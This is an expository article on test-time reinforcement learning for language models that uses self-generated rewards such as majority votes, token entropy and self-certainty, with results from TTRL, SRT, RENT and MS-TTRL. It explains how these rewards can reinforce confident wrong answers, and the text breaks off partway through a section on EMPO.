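# Test-time reinforcement learning on self-generated rewards, and how it can settle on confident errors

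## Reinforcement learning at inference time without correct answers

Developers normally fix a large language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, before releasing it. Test-time reinforcement learning changes the weights while the model is answering questions. The model makes many attempts at a question, or at each question in a small set, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make some of those attempts more likely before the model gives its final answer.

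Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a high reward more probable. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from comparing an output with a known correct answer. At inference time, when a deployed model answers questions, there is no such answer, so the algorithm has to compute a *self-generated reward* from the model's own outputs or probabilities, for instance from how often its attempts agree. Training on such a reward often raises accuracy, but it can also train the model to give the same wrong answer every time.

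### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure draws one of them, so the same question can yield different responses. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to question $x$. A *rollout* is one complete response drawn from the policy. For a mathematics problem, it usually contains written reasoning, called the "chain of thought", followed by a final answer.

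A small program extracts that final answer, typically by searching for a fixed phrase or marker. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after "The answer is" for arithmetic questions. Some rollouts never reach a readable answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, leave those out when they compare answers, and discard a question if none of its rollouts has a readable answer. Extraction suits numbers and multiple-choice letters because a program can match them exactly, which is a large part of why the research concentrates on them.

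Training then samples a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ for a question, gives each a reward $r_i$ (say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other), and moves the weights along the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J \;\approx\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \left(r_i - \bar r\right)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make rollout $y_i$ more probable. The factor $r_i - \bar r$ is the *advantage*. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Subtracting the average makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction.

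Suppose five of the eight rollouts in a group are right. The average reward is 0.625, so each right rollout has an advantage of +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the update.

The advantage also applies to every token in the rollout, though the reward depends only on the final answer. The update therefore lowers the probability of a careful derivation with a slip in the last line and raises the probability of a muddled one that happens to reach the rewarded number.

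### GRPO and the KL penalty

Much of the recent work computes its updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward a response will earn, and measures advantages against that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would need. It also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it clips the update so that there is no further gain from moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its value when the rollouts were sampled. With 64 rollouts per question, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, dividing by the standard deviation gives a single rewarded rollout an advantage of about +7.9 and each of the other 63 about −0.13.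 A rare success therefore has a large effect on the update, and so does a rare error that happens to earn a reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) connects GRPO's large groups to this design, in which an advantage has meaning only relative to the other responses to the same question.

The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on tokens to which a reference model gave little. GRPO multiplies this divergence by a coefficient and subtracts it from the objective it maximizes. In both PPO and GRPO, the penalty was originally meant to limit over-optimization of an imperfect reward.

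The strength of the penalty varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient at 0.04, while Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001 with a different policy-gradient algorithm, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy, so the reference moved along with the model. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory. If the deployed model already favours a wrong answer, even a strong penalty preserves the error, because it keeps the policy close to that model.

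### Training on the test questions

Test-time training, the wider idea of updating weights on test inputs, came to language models from computer vision. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied it to image classifiers that had to cope with noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures. Before classifying a picture, the algorithm rotated copies of it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained part of the network to predict the angle. The angles served as labels that needed no human annotation and were always correct, because the algorithm had applied the rotations itself. The final answer to a mathematics problem cannot be labelled this way.

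The standard version took ten gradient steps on each picture, made its prediction and discarded the updated weights. An online version took one step per picture and kept the updated weights for the next one. On corrupted photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the online version's accuracy was still rising towards the end of a run of 50,000 pictures.

Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, sort the methods by the form in which test data arrive, and the same division serves for language models:

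- **One question.** The algorithm adapts to a single question, or a small batch, and the result has no influence on any other.
- **A fixed test set.** The algorithm has all the questions in advance, without their answers, and may go over them many times before it gives any final answer.
- **A stream.** Questions arrive in sequence, the algorithm uses each only once, and the changes to the weights carry over to the next.

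These settings differ in how many questions a mistake can affect. An error learned on one isolated question disappears when the temporary weights are discarded. Questions in a fixed test set share one set of weights, so training on some of them can improve or worsen the answers to others. In a stream, an early error can affect the answers to all later questions.

Most of the language-model evidence concerns fixed test sets. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward each rollout for matching the most common answer. They train separately on each benchmark and leave streams to future work. For the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, they used 80 passes with 64 rollouts per question, or roughly 150,000 rollouts in total. For the 500 problems of MATH-500, they used ten passes. Shafayat and colleagues also treat the unlabelled test set as a training set.

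An *adaptation run* is the series of weight updates made at inference time on a question or a small test set, starting from the deployed weights and ending with the final answers. Some papers call a single pass over the data an "episode", so one adaptation run on AIME 2024 contains 80 of their episodes. A stream of data has no natural end, so a run on one lasts until the operator restores the deployed weights, if they ever do.

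### Rewards without an answer key

In benchmark experiments, researchers withhold the correct answers from the training algorithm and use them afterwards to measure accuracy. In real use, the answers are missing because people ask models questions they don't have the answers to. Paying experts to supply them takes time and money, and Zuo and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical as tasks grow harder and more numerous. Shafayat and colleagues look further ahead, to problems whose solutions no human knows. Some tasks don't require a known answer because a program can check an attempt, for example by running software against a set of tests. But checking the final number of a word problem is often not much easier than solving the problem again.

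One substitute for a correct answer is a *pseudo-label*, an answer that the model produced itself and that training treats as correct. In image classification, the algorithm labels each unlabelled picture with the class the network predicts, possibly after refining the prediction, and then trains on that label as usual. Pseudo-labels contain errors, and Liang and colleagues list the usual responses: improve the labels, filter out or down-weight the doubtful ones, or choose a training loss that is less sensitive to mistakes.

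A pseudo-label, or any reward built on one, is a *proxy*, a quantity that training optimizes in place of the one people want. A proxy is useful as long as improving it also improves the goal. For test-time training on images, Sun and colleagues derived such a condition for a simple convex model. Roughly, learning to predict the rotation helps when the weight changes that reduce error on the rotation task also tend to reduce error on recognizing the object. This relation is not guaranteed to survive long training. Goodhart's law describes the general problem and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Later writers have distinguished variants of the law by why the measure fails.

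Suppose a household has a kitchen clock and a hall clock but no outside source for the time. As long as the clocks run independently, agreement between them is good evidence that both are right, since two faulty clocks would seldom be wrong by the same amount. Now suppose someone is rewarded for making the clocks agree. The kitchen clock is right and the hall clock is ten minutes slow, and this person sets the kitchen clock by the hall clock. The clocks now agree perfectly, but both are wrong. Their agreement is also no longer evidence that they are right, because after the adjustment they would agree no matter what the time was. Setting the hall clock by the kitchen clock would have made both right and earned the same reward.

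Shafayat and colleagues call the self-generated reward in their method a proxy, and warn that optimizing it can weaken or even reverse its initial correlation with correctness.

### Voting and self-training before 2025

Agreement among a language model's responses was first used to choose an answer, without any training. In *self-consistency*, a method introduced by Wang and colleagues, the model samples many rollouts for a question, a program extracts the answers, and the most frequent one becomes the output. This is called the *majority answer*, though it need not have more than half of the votes. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even very different ones, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 rollouts per question, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on the grade-school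 mathematics problems of GSM8K. The far weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the response (normalized for length) gave PaLM almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, because those probabilities were close together and hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used the votes as training data. They sampled 32 rollouts per question from the same 540-billion-parameter model, kept those that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on them without access to the correct answers. GSM8K accuracy, with voting both before and after, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They acknowledged that the majority answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". The errors were tolerable because, on the GSM8K training questions, the majority answer was right more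 often when its *vote share*, the fraction of rollouts that reached it, was larger. Wrong majority answers tended to have fewer rollouts behind them and so contributed fewer training examples. Huang, Gu and colleagues measured this relationship before the model had trained on its own votes.

*Semantic Voting* (2025) traces the development from there to a method that trains on preferences between the most-voted and least-voted answers, and then to TTRL, which uses the vote as a reinforcement-learning reward. It also notes that all of these methods are limited to answers that a program can match exactly, because they rely on voting.

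The main hazard of training a model on its own labels was already known by then as *confirmation bias*. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* for image classifiers that learn from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. The network makes a wrong prediction, trains on it, becomes more confident in it, and then tends to be hard to correct. Early in training, when most predictions are wrong, the network also tended to assign every picture to the same class, so Arazo and colleagues added a penalty against this.

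On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, naive pseudo-labelling with 4,000 labelled pictures gave an error rate of 11.40%. Training on blends of two pictures and their labels, which lowers the network's confidence, cut the error to 7.16%. With only 500 labelled pictures, blending alone left the error at 32.10%, so Arazo and colleagues also required a minimum number of correctly labelled pictures in every training batch. A model adapting at inference time has no correct answers to the questions it is given.

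## Majority vote as the reward

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) uses a majority vote among the model's own rollouts in place of the missing correct answer. Zuo and colleagues released the method in April 2025 and updated both the paper and the code in May. NeurIPS accepted the paper that September. Some cited figures come from the April version and differ from the later ones.

### The training loop

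In each pass over the test set, TTRL goes through these steps for every question:

1. The model, with its current weights, samples 64 rollouts.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout.
3. The program counts the answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
4. Each rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. GRPO updates the weights using 32 of the 64 rollouts.

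Zuo and colleagues vote with all 64 rollouts but train on only half of them to save computation. In the next pass, they sample new rollouts from the updated model and vote again. Small, difficult sets need more passes for enough exploration, so they ran 10 passes on MATH-500, 30 on AMC (problems from the American Mathematics Competitions) and 80 on AIME 2024.

For a question $x$ with majority answer $y^*$, the objective is

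$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(y, y^*) \right], \qquad r(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer of } y \text{ is } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The expected reward is the probability that a new rollout gives the majority answer $y^*$, and the average reward over all the voting rollouts is the vote share. Maximizing this objective means raising the vote share of whichever answer is ahead, whether or not it is correct. The algorithm treats $y^*$ as fixed during an update, but $y^*$ comes from the policy's own rollouts, so if another answer takes the lead in a later pass, the reward switches to that answer.

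### One update with eight answers

Suppose eight rollouts for a competition problem end in the answers 204, 204, 204, 113, 113, 25, 540 and 809, and the algorithm trains on all eight. The vote picks 204 with a vote share of 3/8, so three rollouts earn 1 and five earn 0. The average reward is 0.375, so each rollout that gave 204 has an advantage of +0.625, and each of the others has −0.375. GRPO divides these by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.484, giving normalized advantages of +1.29 and −0.77.

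Such an update can be illustrated with a toy policy that chooses directly among the five answers, with one adjustable score for each and starting probabilities equal to the frequencies above. With a step size of 1 and no clipping or KL penalty, a single update raises the probability of 204 from 37.5% to 52.7%. The probability of 113 falls from 25% to 17.8%, and each of the three remaining answers falls from 12.5% to 9.8%. A real update is much smaller, and it also affects the answers to other questions because they depend on the same weights.

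The calculation is the same whichever answer is correct. If 204 is right, the update helps, but if 113 is right, the update cuts the right answer's probability by more than a quarter and makes 204 more likely to win the next vote. The stray answers 25, 540 and 809 are wrong in both cases and get a reward of 0, which is part of why training on a wrong vote can still do some good.

### Results by model and benchmark

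Zuo and colleagues mainly report *pass@1*, the accuracy of a single sampled response, which they estimate from 16 responses per question. The measure *maj@n* is the accuracy of the majority answer among $n$ responses. The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after TTRL. GPQA here means GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

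| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
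| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The first four are base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. The best-known result is on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about 4 problems in 30 to about 12. Zuo and colleagues describe this as a 211% improvement. They also ran TTRL on two models already trained extensively with reinforcement learning for reasoning. On AIME 2024, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B went from 66.7% to 75.0% and Qwen3-8B, in its thinking mode, from 72.5% to 82.5%.

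Gains on GPQA were much smaller, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and most of these models started only a little above that, so a majority vote was weak evidence of which option was right. Mistral-Nemo, another open model, fell from 0.8% to 0 on AIME 2024. With 16 responses to each of 30 problems, 0.8% is about four correct responses out of 480, so the vote had almost no correct answers to reinforce.

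Zuo and colleagues write that TTRL scales naturally, because larger models produce more accurate votes. Results on mathematics support this for the step from 1.5 to 7 billion weights, but moving from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B added less than a point to the final score on AIME 2024 and less than three on AMC and MATH-500.

The measured gain also depends on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed at 20.0%, although its pass@1 with sampling doubled. Zuo and colleagues repeated the 7B experiment three times with a preview version of their code and got 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%. The spread is one AIME problem, which is worth 3.3 points under greedy decoding.

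### What the gains consist of

Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Accuracy on the easiest level rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, and on the hardest from 22.3% to 39.2%. They conclude that the model did not know enough to learn from the harder questions.

Responses also got shorter in the same experiment, with the average on the easiest level falling from 2,339 tokens to 624. Zuo and colleagues cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, so the original average suggests that many responses ran until the limit. Some of the gain on MATH-500 probably comes from learning to state an answer and stop. The gain from instruction tuning is consistent with this. With greedy decoding, the base model scored 33.0% on MATH-500, and the instruction-tuned version, for which Zuo and colleagues list 3.1 million labelled examples, scored 74.2%.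 The base model reached 80.0% after TTRL without any labels, but it had trained on the test questions themselves. Researchers dispute how much of such a gain is learning and how much is sharpening, the concentration of probability on answers the model already favoured.

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. Accuracy improved on those too, which they take as evidence against overfitting to the test questions. The result is consistent with the model having learned better general habits, which could include both sounder reasoning and finishing its answers.

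TTRL fails at some settings. Zuo and colleagues show two failed runs on AIME 2024, one with an unsuitable sampling temperature and one with an unsuitable batch size. Temperature controls how evenly sampling spreads its choices over the possible tokens. In both runs, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, stayed high. For hard benchmarks, they recommend a temperature of 1.0 over 0.6. Researchers can confirm a failure against the withheld answers, but an operator without answers would have to recognize it from the entropy, the average reward or the vote share, the three measures that Zuo and colleagues propose.

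### Going past the initial vote

Plain majority voting, which doesn't change the model's weights, is the baseline TTRL has to beat. Zuo and colleagues regard the accuracy of the initial vote as the upper limit for earlier self-training methods, such as the 2022 work of Huang, Gu and colleagues.

TTRL can make a model's single responses more accurate than its initial majority vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, the average accuracy of single responses after training exceeded that of the initial majority vote over 16 responses (maj@16) by more than 20 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average accuracy over 64 responses after training beat the initial maj@64 on every benchmark, and voting among the trained model's responses raised accuracy further. Zuo and colleagues attribute these gains to repeated voting, because the votes become more accurate as the model improves, and later passes then train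 on better pseudo-labels.

### Training on the leaked answers

Zuo and colleagues also compared TTRL with reinforcement learning that uses the correct answers to the test questions, which they call "RL (leakage)" and treat as an empirical upper bound. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, TTRL's accuracy curve stayed close to that of RL (leakage).

The two methods give identical rewards on every question where the vote is right, so only questions where it is wrong can show a difference between them. Single responses reached 83.4% accuracy on MATH-500 by the end of TTRL, which leaves few such questions. AIME 2024 would be a harder test because the vote there is wrong much more often.

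When no rollout is correct, training with the leaked answer leaves the weights unchanged, whereas TTRL trains the model towards the most frequent wrong answer. Close agreement between the two methods on MATH-500 therefore gives little indication of how TTRL treats questions the model cannot solve.

### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues arrived at the same reward independently and published it in May 2025 as Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). They state on their project page that TTRL is equivalent to SRT used at test time.

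Each SRT iteration takes 16 questions, samples 32 rollouts for each, finds the majority answer to each question and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout that matches it. The update uses all 32 rollouts for each question. A rollout with no readable answer cannot match the majority, so the reward formula gives it 0. SRT therefore also trains the model to finish with a readable answer.

SRT computes its updates with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which measures each rollout against the average of the others:

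$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $k$ is the number of rollouts. In the example with eight answers, rollouts that gave 204 would each have an advantage of +0.71 and the others −0.43. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, which matters most when nearly all rollouts agree. If one rollout out of 32 differs from the rest, its advantage is −1 under RLOO and about −5.6 under GRPO, so at the same learning rate GRPO penalizes that answer much more strongly.

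Shafayat and colleagues used SRT mainly for ordinary training, with separate test questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and, in another run, on 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, the peak accuracy of both runs matched that of training with correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. When they trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, SRT reached about 75% of the accuracy of training with correct answers, and then the model began to give the same answer to every question.

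In their test-time experiment, Shafayat and colleagues compared the model's maj@32 before and after SRT and called the gain "relatively limited, yet noticable". The gain was larger on larger test sets. On AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off quickly. They suggest that with only 30 questions, the model soon gives the same answer to a question in every rollout, so training has nothing left to change.

Zuo and colleagues report a considerable margin over the initial vote with the same starting model, even when they compare single responses after training with the vote before it. The two experiments differ in algorithm, learning rate and number of rollouts, and neither team isolates the cause of the different results. Shafayat and colleagues compare the vote after training with the vote before it, which is the comparison that matters to a user who would otherwise just vote. That comparison also has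 to account for compute, because on AIME 2024 TTRL samples 80 times as many rollouts as a single 64-way vote and also computes weight updates.

### Answers that a vote can count

A vote requires answers that a program can compare. If the program fails to recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, it splits that answer's votes. With essays, proofs or long programs, all 64 outputs will usually differ. The most frequent answer is then an arbitrary pick with one vote, and GRPO would give that rollout a large advantage and make the others less likely.

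The vote also assumes that a question has only one right answer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-TTRL*, study questions that have several. One problem describes a hidden causal network of four nodes, A, B, C and D. Disturbing C affects B and D, disturbing D affects only B, and disturbing B affects nothing. The problem gives no result for disturbing A. C must therefore point to D, and D to B, while an arrow from C to B is optional. No arrow points to A, but A may point to all, some or none of the other three. Sixteen networks fit these observations.

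If eight rollouts split five to three between two of the sixteen valid answers, the vote rewards the five and gives the other three a reward of 0, although all eight are right. Repeated training can then remove every valid answer except one from the model's outputs.

Zhang and colleagues measured this loss with the *recovery rate*, the fraction of a question's valid answers that appear in a fixed number of sampled responses, averaged over the questions. They trained and tested on different questions, so the results show the reward's general effect on the model. After TTRL, Qwen3-1.7B answered the causal-network questions with 99.97% accuracy but recovered only 36.9% of the valid networks. In a task that asks for stacks of blocks matching a view from above, accuracy was 99.87% but the recovery rate was 9.1%, because the model had effectively settled on one arrangement for each question.

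With a different model, Phi-4-mini, TTRL ended the block task at 10.34% accuracy with all five random seeds. That is 3 correct answers out of 29 test questions, as one would expect from a model that gives a fixed answer to each question and is wrong on 26 of them.

A simple remedy would be to reward the two, three or four most frequent answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, giving rarer answers larger rewards so that the model would keep producing them. On the causal-network questions, accuracy fell from 99.97% to 18.95% when they rewarded the top two answers, and to 1.29% when they rewarded the top three. On a third task, which asks for logical expressions that fit given observations, rewarding the top four improved recovery from 31.0% to 39.1% but cut accuracy from 81.8% to 45.5%. Zhang and colleagues call the problem the "Frequency Conflict". Under a vote, rare answers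 count as probably wrong, but preserving variety requires rewarding them, and frequency alone cannot distinguish a rare valid answer from a rare mistake.

Their method, MS-TTRL, takes the judgement of correctness away from the vote. The model checks each distinct answer against the conditions of the problem in eight separate trials. An answer that passes at least seven counts as correct, and one that passes four or fewer counts as wrong and earns 0. Those in between earn their pass rate as the reward, and the model checks them again on the next visit. An answer that counts as correct earns

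$$0.9 + 0.1 \times \frac{G}{n}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts and $n$ is the number that gave this answer. With eight rollouts, an answer that appears once earns 1.7 and an answer that appears in all eight earns 1.0. When Zhang and colleagues applied the bonus for rarity without limiting it to answers that had passed the check, accuracy on the causal-network questions fell from 93.75% to 59.59%.

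Across the three tasks, MS-TTRL took about 23% more training time than TTRL. On the block task, it raised the recovery rate from 9.1% to 28.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 9.1% to 57.1% for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy close to 99% for both models. On the causal-network questions, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by about six points while its recovery rate rose by nine. The method depends on the model's ability to check an answer, and checking is easier for these small puzzles than for an open scientific question.

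In the fourth task, MACE-Math, the model must find a number with a given property, such as being prime, in a given interval. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 34.4% of the valid answers after TTRL, 44.3% after MS-TTRL and 68.2% after training with correct labels. The untrained model also recovered more valid answers than the MS-TTRL model, so even the corrected reward narrowed the range of right answers the model gave on this task.

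## The model's confidence as the reward

Several methods from 2025 replace the vote with rewards computed from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes. These *confidence rewards* assume that a model is right more often when it concentrates its probability on few options. They work on any text, including essays and proofs that a vote cannot score, and they give a graded score instead of 0 or 1.

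Because confidence rewards are graded, they also affect when training stops. Once all the rollouts for a question agree, a reward based on voting no longer changes the weights, but the rollouts' confidence rewards still differ slightly. GRPO's normalization magnifies these differences, so training on that question continues.

### Token entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. For the model's distribution $p_t$ over the vocabulary $V$ at position $t$ in a response, it is

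$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a confident model might assign probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, for an entropy of 0.17 (using natural logarithms). A hesitant model might assign 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for an entropy of 1.28. The maximum entropy is 1.39, when all four tokens are equally likely, and the minimum is 0.

The reward for a rollout $y$ of $T$ tokens is the average entropy with its sign reversed:

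$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

A rollout of 100 tokens, with the confident distribution at 90 positions and the hesitant one at 10, earns −0.28.

This reward uses the whole distribution at each position, whichever token the sampler draws. A similar reward averages the log-probabilities of only the drawn tokens, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call it trajectory-level entropy in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). If the sampler draws a 0.01 token from the confident distribution, that position contributes −4.6 to the sum instead of −0.17. The two rewards agree when averaged over many draws.

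In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lowered entropy through reinforcement learning, through fine-tuning without labels, and by adjusting the model's raw token scores at inference time, which leaves the weights unchanged. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), their premise was that instruction-tuned models can already reason better than their usual outputs suggest.

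*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that training for a few steps on a single unlabelled example matches or beats reinforcement learning with large-scale supervision. One example can teach very little mathematics, so the paper attributes the gain to rearranging the model's existing knowledge.

### RENT on the test questions

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the entropy reward for test-time training in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* and named the method RENT. Its closest predecessor is Tent (2020), which lowered the entropy of an image classifier's predictions on test images.

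The experiments used GRPO with five rollouts per question to adapt six instruction-tuned models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to each of five benchmarks separately. Except on GSM8K, the models were trained and tested on the same questions.

Models often lose points on such benchmarks by putting the answer in the wrong format. To separate improvements in formatting from improvements in reasoning, Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained each model with a *format reward*, which is 1 for a response in the required format and 0 otherwise. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent before training, after training on the format reward alone, and after RENT.

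| Model (instruction-tuned) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.7 / 15.0 / 16.8 | 0.2 / 1.5 / 3.3 | 17.9 / 24.0 / 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 / 53.3 / 54.8 | 6.1 / 8.6 / 8.2 | 20.6 / 28.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.8 / 55.8 / 59.7 | 2.6 / 5.4 / 7.2 | 24.7 / 27.1 / 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.4 / 75.6 / 81.0 | 9.2 / 11.7 / 14.5 | 24.4 / 27.6 / 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2 / 77.4 / 82.3 | 11.0 / 15.6 / 27.0 | 31.1 / 33.8 / 36.5 |
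| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.4 / 87.3 / 88.2 | 14.3 / 15.4 / 16.7 | 22.5 / 34.0 / 40.0 |

RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and trailed it by less than a point in the other five. Even so, some of RENT's big gains were due in large part to formatting. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 17.5 points on GPQA with RENT and 11.5 with the format reward alone.

Prabhudesai and colleagues cite GSM8K, where training and test questions differ, as evidence that RENT does more than overfit. This evidence is thin, because the format reward did slightly better than RENT there for three of the six models, and only Mistral-7B did much better with RENT than with the format reward (49.2% against 39.3%).

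They then compared four rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RENT averaged 57.7% over the five benchmarks, their own implementation of TTRL's vote averaged 55.9%, and Intuitor, which rewards a different measure of confidence, averaged 55.5%. RENT's lead over the vote comes entirely from AIME 2024, where it scored 27.0% against 17.2%. Over the other four benchmarks, the vote averaged 65.6% and RENT 65.4%. The vote may also have used only five rollouts per question, which would make it much weaker than TTRL's vote over 64.

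The fourth reward was 0 or 1 at random, regardless of the response. It raised the average from 50.2% to 52.8%, about a third of RENT's gain. Prabhudesai and colleagues report no run trained with correct answers, and acknowledge that RENT does not perform as well as methods that use them.

Before training, they also checked which tokens' entropy best indicates a correct response. Low entropy in the last part of a response correlated with correctness much more strongly than low entropy in the first part. The entropy of the final answer's tokens alone was a poor indicator, probably because the preceding reasoning has already determined the answer, so the model writes it with near certainty whether or not the reasoning was sound.

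Confidence and accuracy rose together during training. Confidence was the reward, so it would have risen whether or not accuracy did. The increase in both therefore does not show that a confident answer from the trained model is still more likely to be right.

### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Its reward, *self-certainty*, is the average KL divergence of the model's next-token distribution from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

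$$r(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\log p_t(v)$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the opposite order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, U)$ equals $\log|V| - H(p_t)$, so maximizing it is the same as minimizing entropy. The order used by Intuitor gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including those the model would almost never produce. The two measures can therefore disagree, as the four-token vocabulary shows:

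| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

The last distribution is almost a coin toss between two tokens, yet it has the highest self-certainty because the other two tokens are so improbable. Real vocabularies have thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them are improbable at any position. Self-certainty therefore depends much more on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens than on how it divides probability among the likely ones.

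### Agreement between clusters of answers

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduced Entropy-Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which lies between confidence rewards and the vote. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts for each unlabelled question and sorts them into clusters with the same meaning. A small language model can judge whether two responses mean the same, so the method does not depend on exact matching. The quantity to be lowered is *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the distribution over clusters, and the reward for a rollout is the share of rollouts in its cluster:

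$$r(y_i) = \frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

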